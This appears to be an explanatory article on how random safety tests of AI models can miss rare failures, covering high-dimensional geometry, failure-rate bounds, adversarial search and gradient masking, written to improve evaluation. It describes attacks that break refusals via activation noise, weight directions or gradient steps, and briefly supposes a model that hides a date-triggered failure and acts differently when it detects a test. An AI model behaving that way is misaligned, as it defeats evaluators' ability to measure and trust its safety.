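# Why random safety tests of AI models can miss rare failures, and what to use instead

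## Random tests, guided search and directions in a model

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models for safety before and after release, for instance to see whether a chat model will explain how to build a weapon or whether a self-driving system will crash. In many of these tests, the tester draws prompts at random from a large pool, or adds random noise to the model's inputs or internals, and counts the failures. A random test here means one that draws every trial from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier results. Such tests are easy to run, require no theory of where the failures lie and give an unbiased estimate of how common failures are, but they can miss a failure altogether.

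Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied simple networks that turn a list of numbers into one score, whose sign is the network's answer. Suppose the input to such a network has 10,000 numbers and a length of 100 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The score is +1, and the network fails if a small change to the input turns the score negative. Suppose also that the gradient, the list of derivatives giving how fast the score changes as each input number changes, has length 1. A tester adds random noise of length 2 to the original input, 1,000 separate times. A typical draw moves the score up or down by about 0.02, and the worst of the 1,000 almost certainly lowers it by less than 0.1. The network passes every trial. The tester then computes the gradient and takes one step of length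 2 against it. This change is no larger than the random ones, but it takes the score from +1 to about −1, and the network fails.

The figures are an illustration, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that in random networks of this kind, a single gradient step flips the answer with high probability, and that the step is shorter than the input by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Random noise does so little because it spreads over all 10,000 dimensions, while the score near this input depends on movement along one line. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates the same effect in trained image classifiers. The boundary where the classifier changes its answer looks far away in a flat slice through the space of images along two random directions, but close in slices along other directions.

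Some models behave differently. Developers can train a network on such failures until it resists one-step attacks, but multi-step attacks still succeed against it. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that random noise alone, added to the internals of open chat models, was often enough to make them answer requests they had refused.

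### How a language model turns tokens into activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the standard design, the transformer. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large current models use thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more. In each block, an attention layer brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feedforward layer then transforms each vector separately. In a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross a road, attention can bring information from "chicken" and "road" into the vector for "it", which could refer to either. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own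 weights (the numbers learned in training).

Each layer adds its output to the token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. If it has 4,000 numbers, it is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1, and moving along it changes all 4,000 numbers in fixed proportions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts, while a direction across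 many neurons tracks one of them, so researchers care more about directions than about single numbers in the activation. A sensitive direction is one along which a small change alters the behaviour that the tester cares about.

One way testers change an activation h is to perturb it, which means making a small change, such as replacing h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the distance. Testers can choose the direction or pick it at random, and a fair comparison of the two uses the same distance for both. Testers can also perturb inputs and weights, because these are lists of numbers too.

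To ablate something is to remove it. Ablating a direction replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which removes the part of the activation that lies along v. Ablating a component, such as an attention head, sets its output to zero or to an uninformative value such as its average. Activation patching is a related method. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, defines it as inserting an activation from one input into the model's run on another and measuring how the output changes.

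Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector, the steering vector, to its activations while it runs. For example, a developer might steer a model towards a more formal tone. The vector can have side effects on safety, which ablation can sometimes remove. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method for learning a harmful direction that can be removed from a steering vector without losing its intended effect.

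### Where safety tests sample at random

Testers add random noise to a model's inputs to check whether its answers are stable under ordinary disturbance, such as a grainy image. They add noise to its weights to find out how much the weights can change before the model becomes unsafe. This matters because companies keep training models after release and customers fine-tune them (train them further on their own data), which changes the weights each time. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced a test that moves a model's weights in a random direction and scores the model's safety at each distance. In the version that *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes, the tester does this for 100 random directions and averages the results. When models score higher, more harmful training data is needed to make them unsafe. This correlation is the evidence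 that the test is useful, although fine-tuning does not move the weights randomly.

A tester can remove heads, neurons or whole layers to learn which of them a behaviour depends on. Removing parts at random shows whether the behaviour can survive damage in general, and it also provides a baseline. If someone claims that ten particular heads are responsible for a model's refusals, removing ten others at random should affect refusals much less.

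Adding a random vector to a model's activations is similarly useful in two ways. It tests whether refusals hold up when the model's internal state shifts a little, and it provides a baseline for steering vectors. If a steering vector changes behaviour no more than a random vector of equal length, the comparison gives no evidence that its direction is special.

The most familiar place to look for failures is the prompt. The tester draws prompts from a pool that resembles real use and records the answers to estimate how often the model will fail in use. The answers also vary by chance, because most chat models sample their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A rollout is one complete output sampled in this way, and the query risk of a prompt is the probability that a rollout from it is a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating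 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations concentrate on which inputs cause harm and disregard this randomness in the outputs. Red-teaming also works on prompts, but people or other models write them to make the model fail.

### Sampling and searching

Guided search is the main alternative to random testing. Each trial uses feedback from earlier ones, such as a score, a gradient or a judge's verdict. Guided search that aims to make the model fail is called adversarial search. A red-teamer who rewrites a prompt after each refusal is doing this by hand. Gradient-guided search follows the derivative of a failure score with respect to the thing under test, as in the opening example. This is harder with prompts, because words can't be changed by small amounts. A common solution is to use the gradient to choose which token swaps to try, and then test them.

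Importance sampling is instead used to estimate a failure rate. The tester draws trials from a proposal, a distribution in which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for the difference from ordinary use. If the proposal produces a certain failing prompt 1,000 times as often as ordinary use does, each such failure counts as one thousandth of a failure. The average of these weighted counts over all trials is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary failure rate, provided the proposal can produce every kind of failure that ordinary use can.

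The word "random" causes some confusion here, because much guided search also uses random draws. Random sampling ignores the results of earlier trials, while random search makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. Suppose that a model fails only when a prompt has the right word in each of ten places, with 100 possible words for each place. Random sampling finds such a prompt once in 10²⁰ draws on average. Random search changes one randomly chosen word at a time, and if the score counts how many words are right, it needs about 3,000 trials on average. But if the score only records whether the model failed, a prompt with nine right words scores the same as one with none, so the search has no improvements to keep and does no better than random sampling.

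Real failures often give this kind of all-or-nothing score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. In the median case, it fell about once in 110,000 random starting poses, too rarely for a search to learn from. They trained a second network to predict falls, using records from earlier stages of training, when the humanoid fell more often. They then drew batches of random poses and tried only the pose with the highest predicted risk in each batch. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 trials. The method depends on the finished system failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures, which was true of the humanoid but may not be true of other systems.

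### Does a failure exist, and how often will it happen?

Uesato and colleagues also distinguished failure search, which looks for at least one failure, from risk estimation, which measures how often failures occur under ordinary conditions. On the humanoid, guided methods cut the number of trials needed to find one fall by a factor of about 3,100. They cut the number needed for an estimate of the fall rate that was right to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, from 510,000 to 15,000, a 34-fold reduction. The reduction was smaller for risk estimation because an estimate of the rate must account for every way of falling that matters, while a search can stop at the first fall.

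A model can stay safe under most random changes to its weights and still fail badly under a particular one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested random changes to the weights of the model Qwen2.5-7B. From 100,000 samples they concluded, with 99% confidence, that at a moderate level of noise more than 90% of random directions left the model's safety score unchanged. When they used optimisation to look for the worst direction, a small change along it ruined the model's safety and its other abilities.

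Guided search can prove that a model has failures by finding one, but it cannot prove that a model has none, because a search that finds nothing may have missed them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on the newspaper articles it reads, but a capable model might detect other details that do not fit and continue to behave well. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one.

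Random sampling, by contrast, measures common failures well, but n trials without a failure cannot rule out failure rates much below one in n. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Such rates still matter for a widely used model that gets a billion queries a day. A failure rate of one in ten million would mean 100 failures a day, yet a test of 10,000 random prompts would almost certainly show none. Rare failures may also become much more likely when the inputs change, a danger that motivates Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024).

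Much of the disagreement about random testing comes from mixing these two questions. Suppose one evaluator runs 10,000 sampled prompts, sees no failure and reports that the model is safe. Another breaks the same model in an afternoon with a strange string of characters and reports that the first test was worthless. The two results are compatible, because failures can be rare among prompts like those sampled and still exist outside that pool. If the worry is an attacker who can keep trying, the second result matters more, because the attacker will also be searching for failures. If the worry is harm to ordinary users, who will never type that string, the evaluator needs a failure rate, which one successful attack does not provide.

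## How to work out what a random test can rule out

A random test finds a failure only if a trial lands in the failure region, the set of inputs, perturbations or outputs that count as failures. The chance of this depends on the number of trials and the failure region's share of the sampled distribution. Testers can often calculate that share from geometry when they add random noise to a vector, but when they sample prompts they usually have to infer it from the results.

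### How far random noise moves a model along one direction

Suppose a model's activations have d = 4,096 numbers and its refusals depend on one sensitive direction, v. A tester adds isotropic noise, which is random noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. The cosine of the angle between the noise and v is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Noise of length L moves the activation along v by L times this cosine.

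*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) works out the typical size of this cosine. Since the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, we can choose the axes so that v is the first one. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which for d = 4,096 is 1/64, or about 0.016.

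The chance of a much larger cosine follows from how programs generate random directions. They draw d independent numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and divide them all by the length of the resulting vector. In high dimensions this length is almost always close to √d, so the cosine is very nearly Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With √d = 64, a cosine of 0.1 is 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian number is at least that far above the mean about 8 times in 100 billion.

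The chance is about 7 in 100 billion when calculated from the exact density of the cosine t, which *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) gives as proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). The chance doubles if moving either way along v would cause a failure. The Gaussian curve is usually a good substitute for the exact density. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) found that the distribution of the angle is already close to Gaussian in five dimensions.

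Drawing more random directions helps very little here. On average, the direction closest to v has a cosine of about 0.05 with it among 1,000 draws, and about 0.076 among a million.

Larger perturbations help much more. Suppose the model fails when its activation moves at least 2 units along v, whatever happens in the other directions. A tester who knows v can cause the failure with a perturbation of length 2. Random noise of length L causes the failure only if its cosine with v is at least 2/L, which is 128/L standard deviations above the mean.

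| Length of the noise | Cosine needed | Standard deviations | Chance per draw | Draws for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 7 in 100 billion | 43 billion |
| 40 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,500 | 4,400 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 130 |
| 128 | 0.016 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 18 |

Doubling the perturbation's length from 20 to 40 makes a failure about ten million times as likely. But almost all of the extra length goes into the other 4,095 directions. If the activation has a length of 100, noise of length 128 overwhelms it, and the model may produce gibberish or fail for reasons unrelated to v. Some failures also occur only when the rest of the activation stays roughly normal, and a test with large noise would miss those failures. So a larger perturbation only partly makes up for not knowing the direction.

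In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measure robustness as the greatest length at which no more than a chosen share of random perturbations change a classifier's answer. They proved that for linear classifiers, this length is proportional to √d times the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the answer, where d is the number of input dimensions.

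### When a failure depends on several directions

If a behaviour depends on k directions at right angles to each other, each direction contains on average 1/d of the noise's squared length, so together they contain k/d. For k = 10 and d = 4,096, this is 0.24%. The square root of 0.0024 is about 0.05, so the part of the noise in these ten directions is about 5% as long as the whole.

The share of the noise's squared length that falls in the ten directions varies little from draw to draw. A bound quoted by Bandeira and colleagues implies that this share reaches 1% in fewer than one draw in 4,000. If a combined push of length 2 in the ten directions makes the model fail, the noise needs a length of about 40 to cause failures often. With only one sensitive direction, the noise would need a length of 128 to move the activation a typical 2 units along it. With 1,000, a length of 4 would be enough,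 because half of the noise's length would land in those directions.

These figures assume that any push within the ten sensitive directions makes the model fail. If only one particular combination of the ten makes it fail, that combination is a single direction, so the table above applies.

### What a run without failures rules out

With sampled prompts, the tester usually doesn't know the shape of the failure region, but can still work out which failure rates would make the observed result unlikely. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of n passes in a row would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call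 this calculation the rule of three.

The rule comes from medicine, where small studies without accidents are common. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, these results were compatible with a rate of such outcomes as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

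Suppose a chat model passes 1,000 random trials and then answers a million similar prompts. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000, so the million answers could include as many as 3,000 failures. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the model would pass all 1,000 trials 37% of the time, and it would then fail on about 1,000 of the million prompts.

The same formula gives the number of trials a tester needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in a million trials, the tester must run about 3 million. The need for so many trials is the main reason to use importance sampling or to forecast rare failures from more common ones.

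A clean run can be strong evidence against common failures, but it is weaker evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, but a model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass them all 59% of the time. Kaur also calculated that a clean run is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A clean run therefore gives an evaluator almost no help in deciding whether the rate is 0.05% or 0.1%.

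An upper bound on a failure rate is the highest rate that the test results leave plausible, so it should not be used as an estimate of the rate itself. A model that passed 1,000 trials has a bound ten times as high as one that passed 10,000, but it may be the safer of the two. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how confusing a bound with an estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To find the chance that she was ill, they needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000, which would imply a 1.8% chance of illness. Their best estimate, which also drew on what experts knew about the test, was 1 in 14,000, which implied a 5.3% chance. Using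 the upper bound as an estimate would have understated her risk, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should combine the data with what they already know. An evaluator who has tested many similar models may have good reason to think that a failure rate is well below 3/n. But when a test finds no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. After ten clean trials, assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral give 95% upper limits on the failure rate from almost zero to 24%. The rule of three needs no such assumptions, so developers and outside evaluators can agree on it more easily.

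The calculation assumes independent trials, but prompts in a benchmark often come in families written from the same template. If a model refuses one prompt in a family, it will probably refuse the rest, so each extra prompt adds less information than an independent one would. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the families when the difference matters.

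### How an average can hide a few risky prompts

All of these bounds apply to an average over prompts, and models with very different risks can have the same average. Suppose every prompt has a query risk of 0.05% on model A. On model B, one prompt in 1,000 has a query risk of 50% and the rest have none. Both models have an average failure rate of 0.05%, so they are equally dangerous for ordinary users taken together. But someone who finds one of model B's risky prompts can get a harmful answer in about two attempts, while any prompt on model A takes about 2,000.

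A tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random and samples one rollout from each has a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure, whether testing model A or model B. If the tester instead draws ten prompts at random and samples 100 rollouts from each, the chance stays at 39% for model A but falls to 1% for model B, because the ten prompts will probably not include a risky one.

More prompts are therefore better for estimating the average or for finding a risky prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows this for averages in general. With T responses in total and M responses per prompt, the variance of the average is (M × V_between + V_within)/T, where V_between measures how much prompts differ and V_within measures how much responses to the same prompt vary. The variance is smallest when M is 1, provided new prompts require no extra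 resources. Using more prompts helps most when prompts differ a lot. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions.

More rollouts per prompt are better for learning about a particular prompt. After one rollout, a tester can't tell whether a prompt fails often or just happened to fail. If the tester repeats a prompt that has failed once, model B will fail again about half the time and model A almost never. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers raised this to 95%. These figures understate the problem for rare failures, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten still counts as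 safe by majority vote.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, argues that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates the risk of repeated use. One of the experiments sampled each prompt 100 times and found failures in about 5.5% of answers at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, and 7.6% at temperature 1. Sampling one answer per prompt would have estimated the same average with more noise, but it could not have shown how the risk is spread across prompts. An average of 5.5% could mean that every prompt fails about one time in 18, or that 5.5% of prompts fail every time. I expect the second is closer to the truth at temperature 0, because repeated answers should be nearly identical.

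Published results do not always make clear which rate they describe. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, could be from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five responses to each flagged prompt were harmful.

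An average over random directions can hide risk in the same way. For example, Chen and colleagues ruined a model's safety by changing its weights along one chosen direction.

### When random sampling is enough

If a fraction p of trials fail, n independent trials find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, 299 trials give a 95% chance. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, so it matters only through its effect on p. High dimension makes failures rare when the failure region is also narrow, but not by itself.

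If a model fails whenever random noise has a positive cosine with v, half of all draws cause a failure in any number of dimensions. If the model fails only when the cosine is at least 0.1, the share of failing draws is 38% in 10 dimensions, 16% in 100 and 7 in 100 billion in 4,096. The share falls because the typical size of the cosine is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 times that typical size.

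A tester can check whether random noise is likely to find a failure by calculating m√d/L, where m is how far the activation must move along one direction to cause the failure, d is the number of dimensions in the activation, and L is the length of the noise. The result is the number of standard deviations to look up in the table. If it is about 3 or less, a few thousand random trials will probably find the failure. At 5, finding it would take about 10 million trials, so the tester should look for the direction another way.

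Random tests find failures in some models but miss them in others. Gu and colleagues broke the refusals of open chat models with random noise alone, so the failure regions of those models must be wide. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a case at the other extreme, a network trained to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point in 500 dimensions lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 1.5 in 10 million. A gradient-guided search that stayed on the spheres still found errors. On the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1, the nearest error it found was on average only 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

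When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors, though this does not prove there were none. They also trained a simpler network whose errors they could calculate exactly. This network was wrong along well over half of its 500 directions, yet its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion because the mistakes along different directions cancelled out at a typical random point.

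On a sphere in many dimensions, any failure region that covers a fixed share of the surface provably lies close to most points. In 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on a sphere of radius 1 to a region covering 1% of it is at most about 0.1. So if random sampling finds failures at a rate of 1%, a small, well-chosen change to most safe points will turn them into failures too. The proof assumes that points are spread evenly over the sphere, but real prompts and activations are not.

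### How to read a "no failures found" result

Suppose a developer reports that a chat model kept refusing harmful prompts when random noise was added to its activations. The testers drew 200 prompts from a larger pool and ran each one ten times, each time adding a new noise vector of length 20 to a 4,096-dimensional activation. They found no failures in the 2,000 runs. A reader can work out in five steps what this result rules out.

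1. Identify the distribution that the testers sampled. Here it is prompts from this pool combined with isotropic noise at one layer, and the result puts no limit on failures elsewhere. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Real attacks may look more like the benchmarks, but the comparison did not include any.

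2. Count the independent trials. There were 2,000 runs but only 200 prompts, and runs of the same prompt may tend to agree. If the testers had used guided search, the count would be far lower. Kaur treats a whole campaign in which each prompt builds on the last as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

3. Compare the size of the perturbation with the number of dimensions. In 2,000 draws of length 20, the furthest that the noise moves the activation along any given direction is about 1.1 units. The test would almost certainly miss a failure that requires a move of 2 units along one direction.

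4. Calculate the bound. If all 2,000 runs were independent, it is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Counting only the prompts gives 3/200, or 1.5%, which holds however strongly the runs of each prompt agree. If the judge that scores the answers catches only half of the harmful ones, both figures double.

5. List the assumptions that remain. The released model must be the one that the testers ran, with the same settings, and it must not behave differently when it detects a test. The reader can then state the result in full: with 95% confidence, and if the judge misses nothing, random noise of length 20 at this layer causes failures in at most 1.5% of runs on prompts from this pool.

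## Testing inputs with random noise and with adversarial perturbations

Researchers have compared random tests with guided search most thoroughly on image classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list. An image is a list of pixel values, so a tester can change those values by any amount in any combination, calculate exact gradients and see immediately whether the label changes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail.

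### How much longer random noise has to be

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares three ways of altering an image until the classifier's label changes. In the worst case, the tester searches every direction for the shortest move that changes the label. In the random case, the tester draws one random direction and moves the image along it until the label changes. In the semi-random case, the tester draws m random directions and searches all combinations of them for the shortest move that changes the label.

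If the boundary between two labels is flat, a random move must be about √d times as long as the worst-case move to cross it, where d is the number of pixel values, because the cosine between a random direction and the direction straight to the boundary is typically 1/√d. A semi-random move, which can combine m random directions, must be only about √(d/m) times as long, because those directions together contain, on average, m/d of the squared length of the direction straight to the boundary. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so a random move must be about 388 times as long as the worst-case one. A search restricted to 1,505 random directions, or 1% of d, needs a move only about 10 times as long.

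Real boundaries are curved, and Fawzi and colleagues measured how much by fitting the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point and stays on one side of it. The more sharply the boundary bends, the smaller this ball is, and if the boundary is flat, the ball can be any size. Their proof for curved boundaries requires the radius of every such ball to be at least about 5d/m times the distance from the image to the boundary. For m = 0.01d, that is 500 times the distance, and the requirement is far stricter for a single random direction.

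For trained networks, the paper examines two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead of measuring these balls. In those slices, the boundaries were nearly flat except at points where several labels met. The paper also measures the distances on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. For values of m from 1% of d up to d, the average semi-random distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The formula therefore works well for searches in random subspaces, at least on these older networks.

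### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard gradient-guided test is projected gradient descent (PGD). It usually limits how far each pixel value can change, for example to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of limiting the length of the whole change. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Change every pixel value by a random amount within the limit.
2. Run the model and compute the loss, a score that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability.
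3. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
4. Raise each pixel value by a fixed step if its derivative is positive, and lower it by the same step if it is negative.
5. Move any pixel value that has passed the limit, or left the scale from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

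In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used an attack with three random starts and 20 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simpler attack, takes one step as large as the limit allows.

PGD raises the loss in small steps from its starting point, so it could stop at a local optimum, where no small change raises the loss although a worse failure exists elsewhere. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested for this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. The runs ended far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, so these networks had many different failures of similar severity.

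Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse failures, though they acknowledged that isolated ones might still exist. The random starts are also a random test, so by the rule of three, 100,000 of them can easily miss a failure that fewer than 3 in 100,000 starts would reach.

### How PGD can miss failures, and how to notice

PGD makes a model look safer than it is if the gradient does not lead to the failures, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

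The researchers found three causes and a way around each. Some defences put the image through a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Other defences changed the image or the network at random, so each gradient reflected only one random draw. For these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many draws. In a third group, the calculation was so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The researchers avoided the long calculation by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

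PGD can also fail on an ordinary model if the tester chooses poor settings. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) attacked ViT-B, a transformer image classifier, with steps of length 0.25. With five steps, the attack succeeded on 55.0% of images when the total change was limited to a length of 1, and on 55.5% when the limit was 2. With 20 steps, the success rates were 86.6% and 91.4%. Five steps of 0.25 cover a distance of only 1.25, which probably explains why doubling the limit barely helped the shorter attack.

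An attack's results also depend on which failure score it follows. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network trained on the most damaging of several random perturbations. The network labelled 33% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, but none under an attack that follows a different score.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient-guided test is not working properly:

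- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack, which suggests that the longer search is stuck at a local optimum.
- An attack that does not use the model's gradients succeeds more often than one that does.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change, although it could then replace the image entirely.
- A much higher limit does not lead to much more success, as with the five-step attack on ViT-B.
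- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the limit finds failures that the gradient-guided attack missed.

The last sign makes random testing useful even where guided search is usually much stronger. But a model can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds noise inside the network and that had passed all five checks. In one of their comparisons, the defence raised accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence. They recommend adding this averaged attack to the checks, but warn that it may not catch every case.

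Testers can reduce the risk of poor settings by using AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. Durgule notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse against AutoAttack.

### Estimating the nearest failure from failures in noise

Random noise can provide information about the worst case if it sometimes causes a failure. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from a simple model in which the failure region is a half-space, meaning that everything beyond a flat boundary is a failure.

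Suppose the nearest failure is at a distance D from the image, and the tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Along the line from the image to that failure, the noise is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The noise causes a failure when it moves the image more than D along this line, and movement in other directions makes no difference. The failure rate μ is therefore Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Solving for D gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

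For example, suppose σ is 0.1 and 1% of noisy copies fail. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest failure is 0.23 away from the original image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, have 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The nearest failure is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

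Ford and colleagues checked this on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed and compared it with the distance to the nearest failure that PGD could find. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. The largest difference was in a network trained on adversarial perturbations, where the nearest failures found were farther away than predicted. PGD may have missed closer failures, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

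The formula can still be wrong for a particular model. One network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was trained on small adversarial changes and became resistant to them. It labelled only 78% of images correctly in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It had probably learned to turn each grey pixel black or white, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

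If 1% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of a failure, whatever the shape of the failure region. A similar result holds for points spread evenly over a sphere. This result does not apply to the original image, so the tester has to rely on the half-space model there.

Noise tests can also expose masked gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that masked gradients and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If these defences had moved the decision boundary away from the images, accuracy in noise should have improved.

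### What zero failures in noise can rule out

Suppose instead that all n noisy copies keep the correct label. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, and the half-space formula converts this bound into a minimum distance to the nearest failure. With σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.27 for 1,000 copies and 0.45 for a million, so a thousand times as many trials less than doubles it. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the failure rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest failure to be more than 5 away. Confirming such a rate would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials without a failure.

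Without the half-space model, a noise test that finds no failures doesn't give a minimum distance to the nearest failure. A narrow failure region can come very close to the image while taking up almost none of the space that the noise covers. The theorem about noisy copies doesn't provide a minimum either, because it only converts a known failure rate into a maximum distance. Failures in noise are therefore good evidence that adversarial failures are near, but finding none is weak evidence that they are far away.

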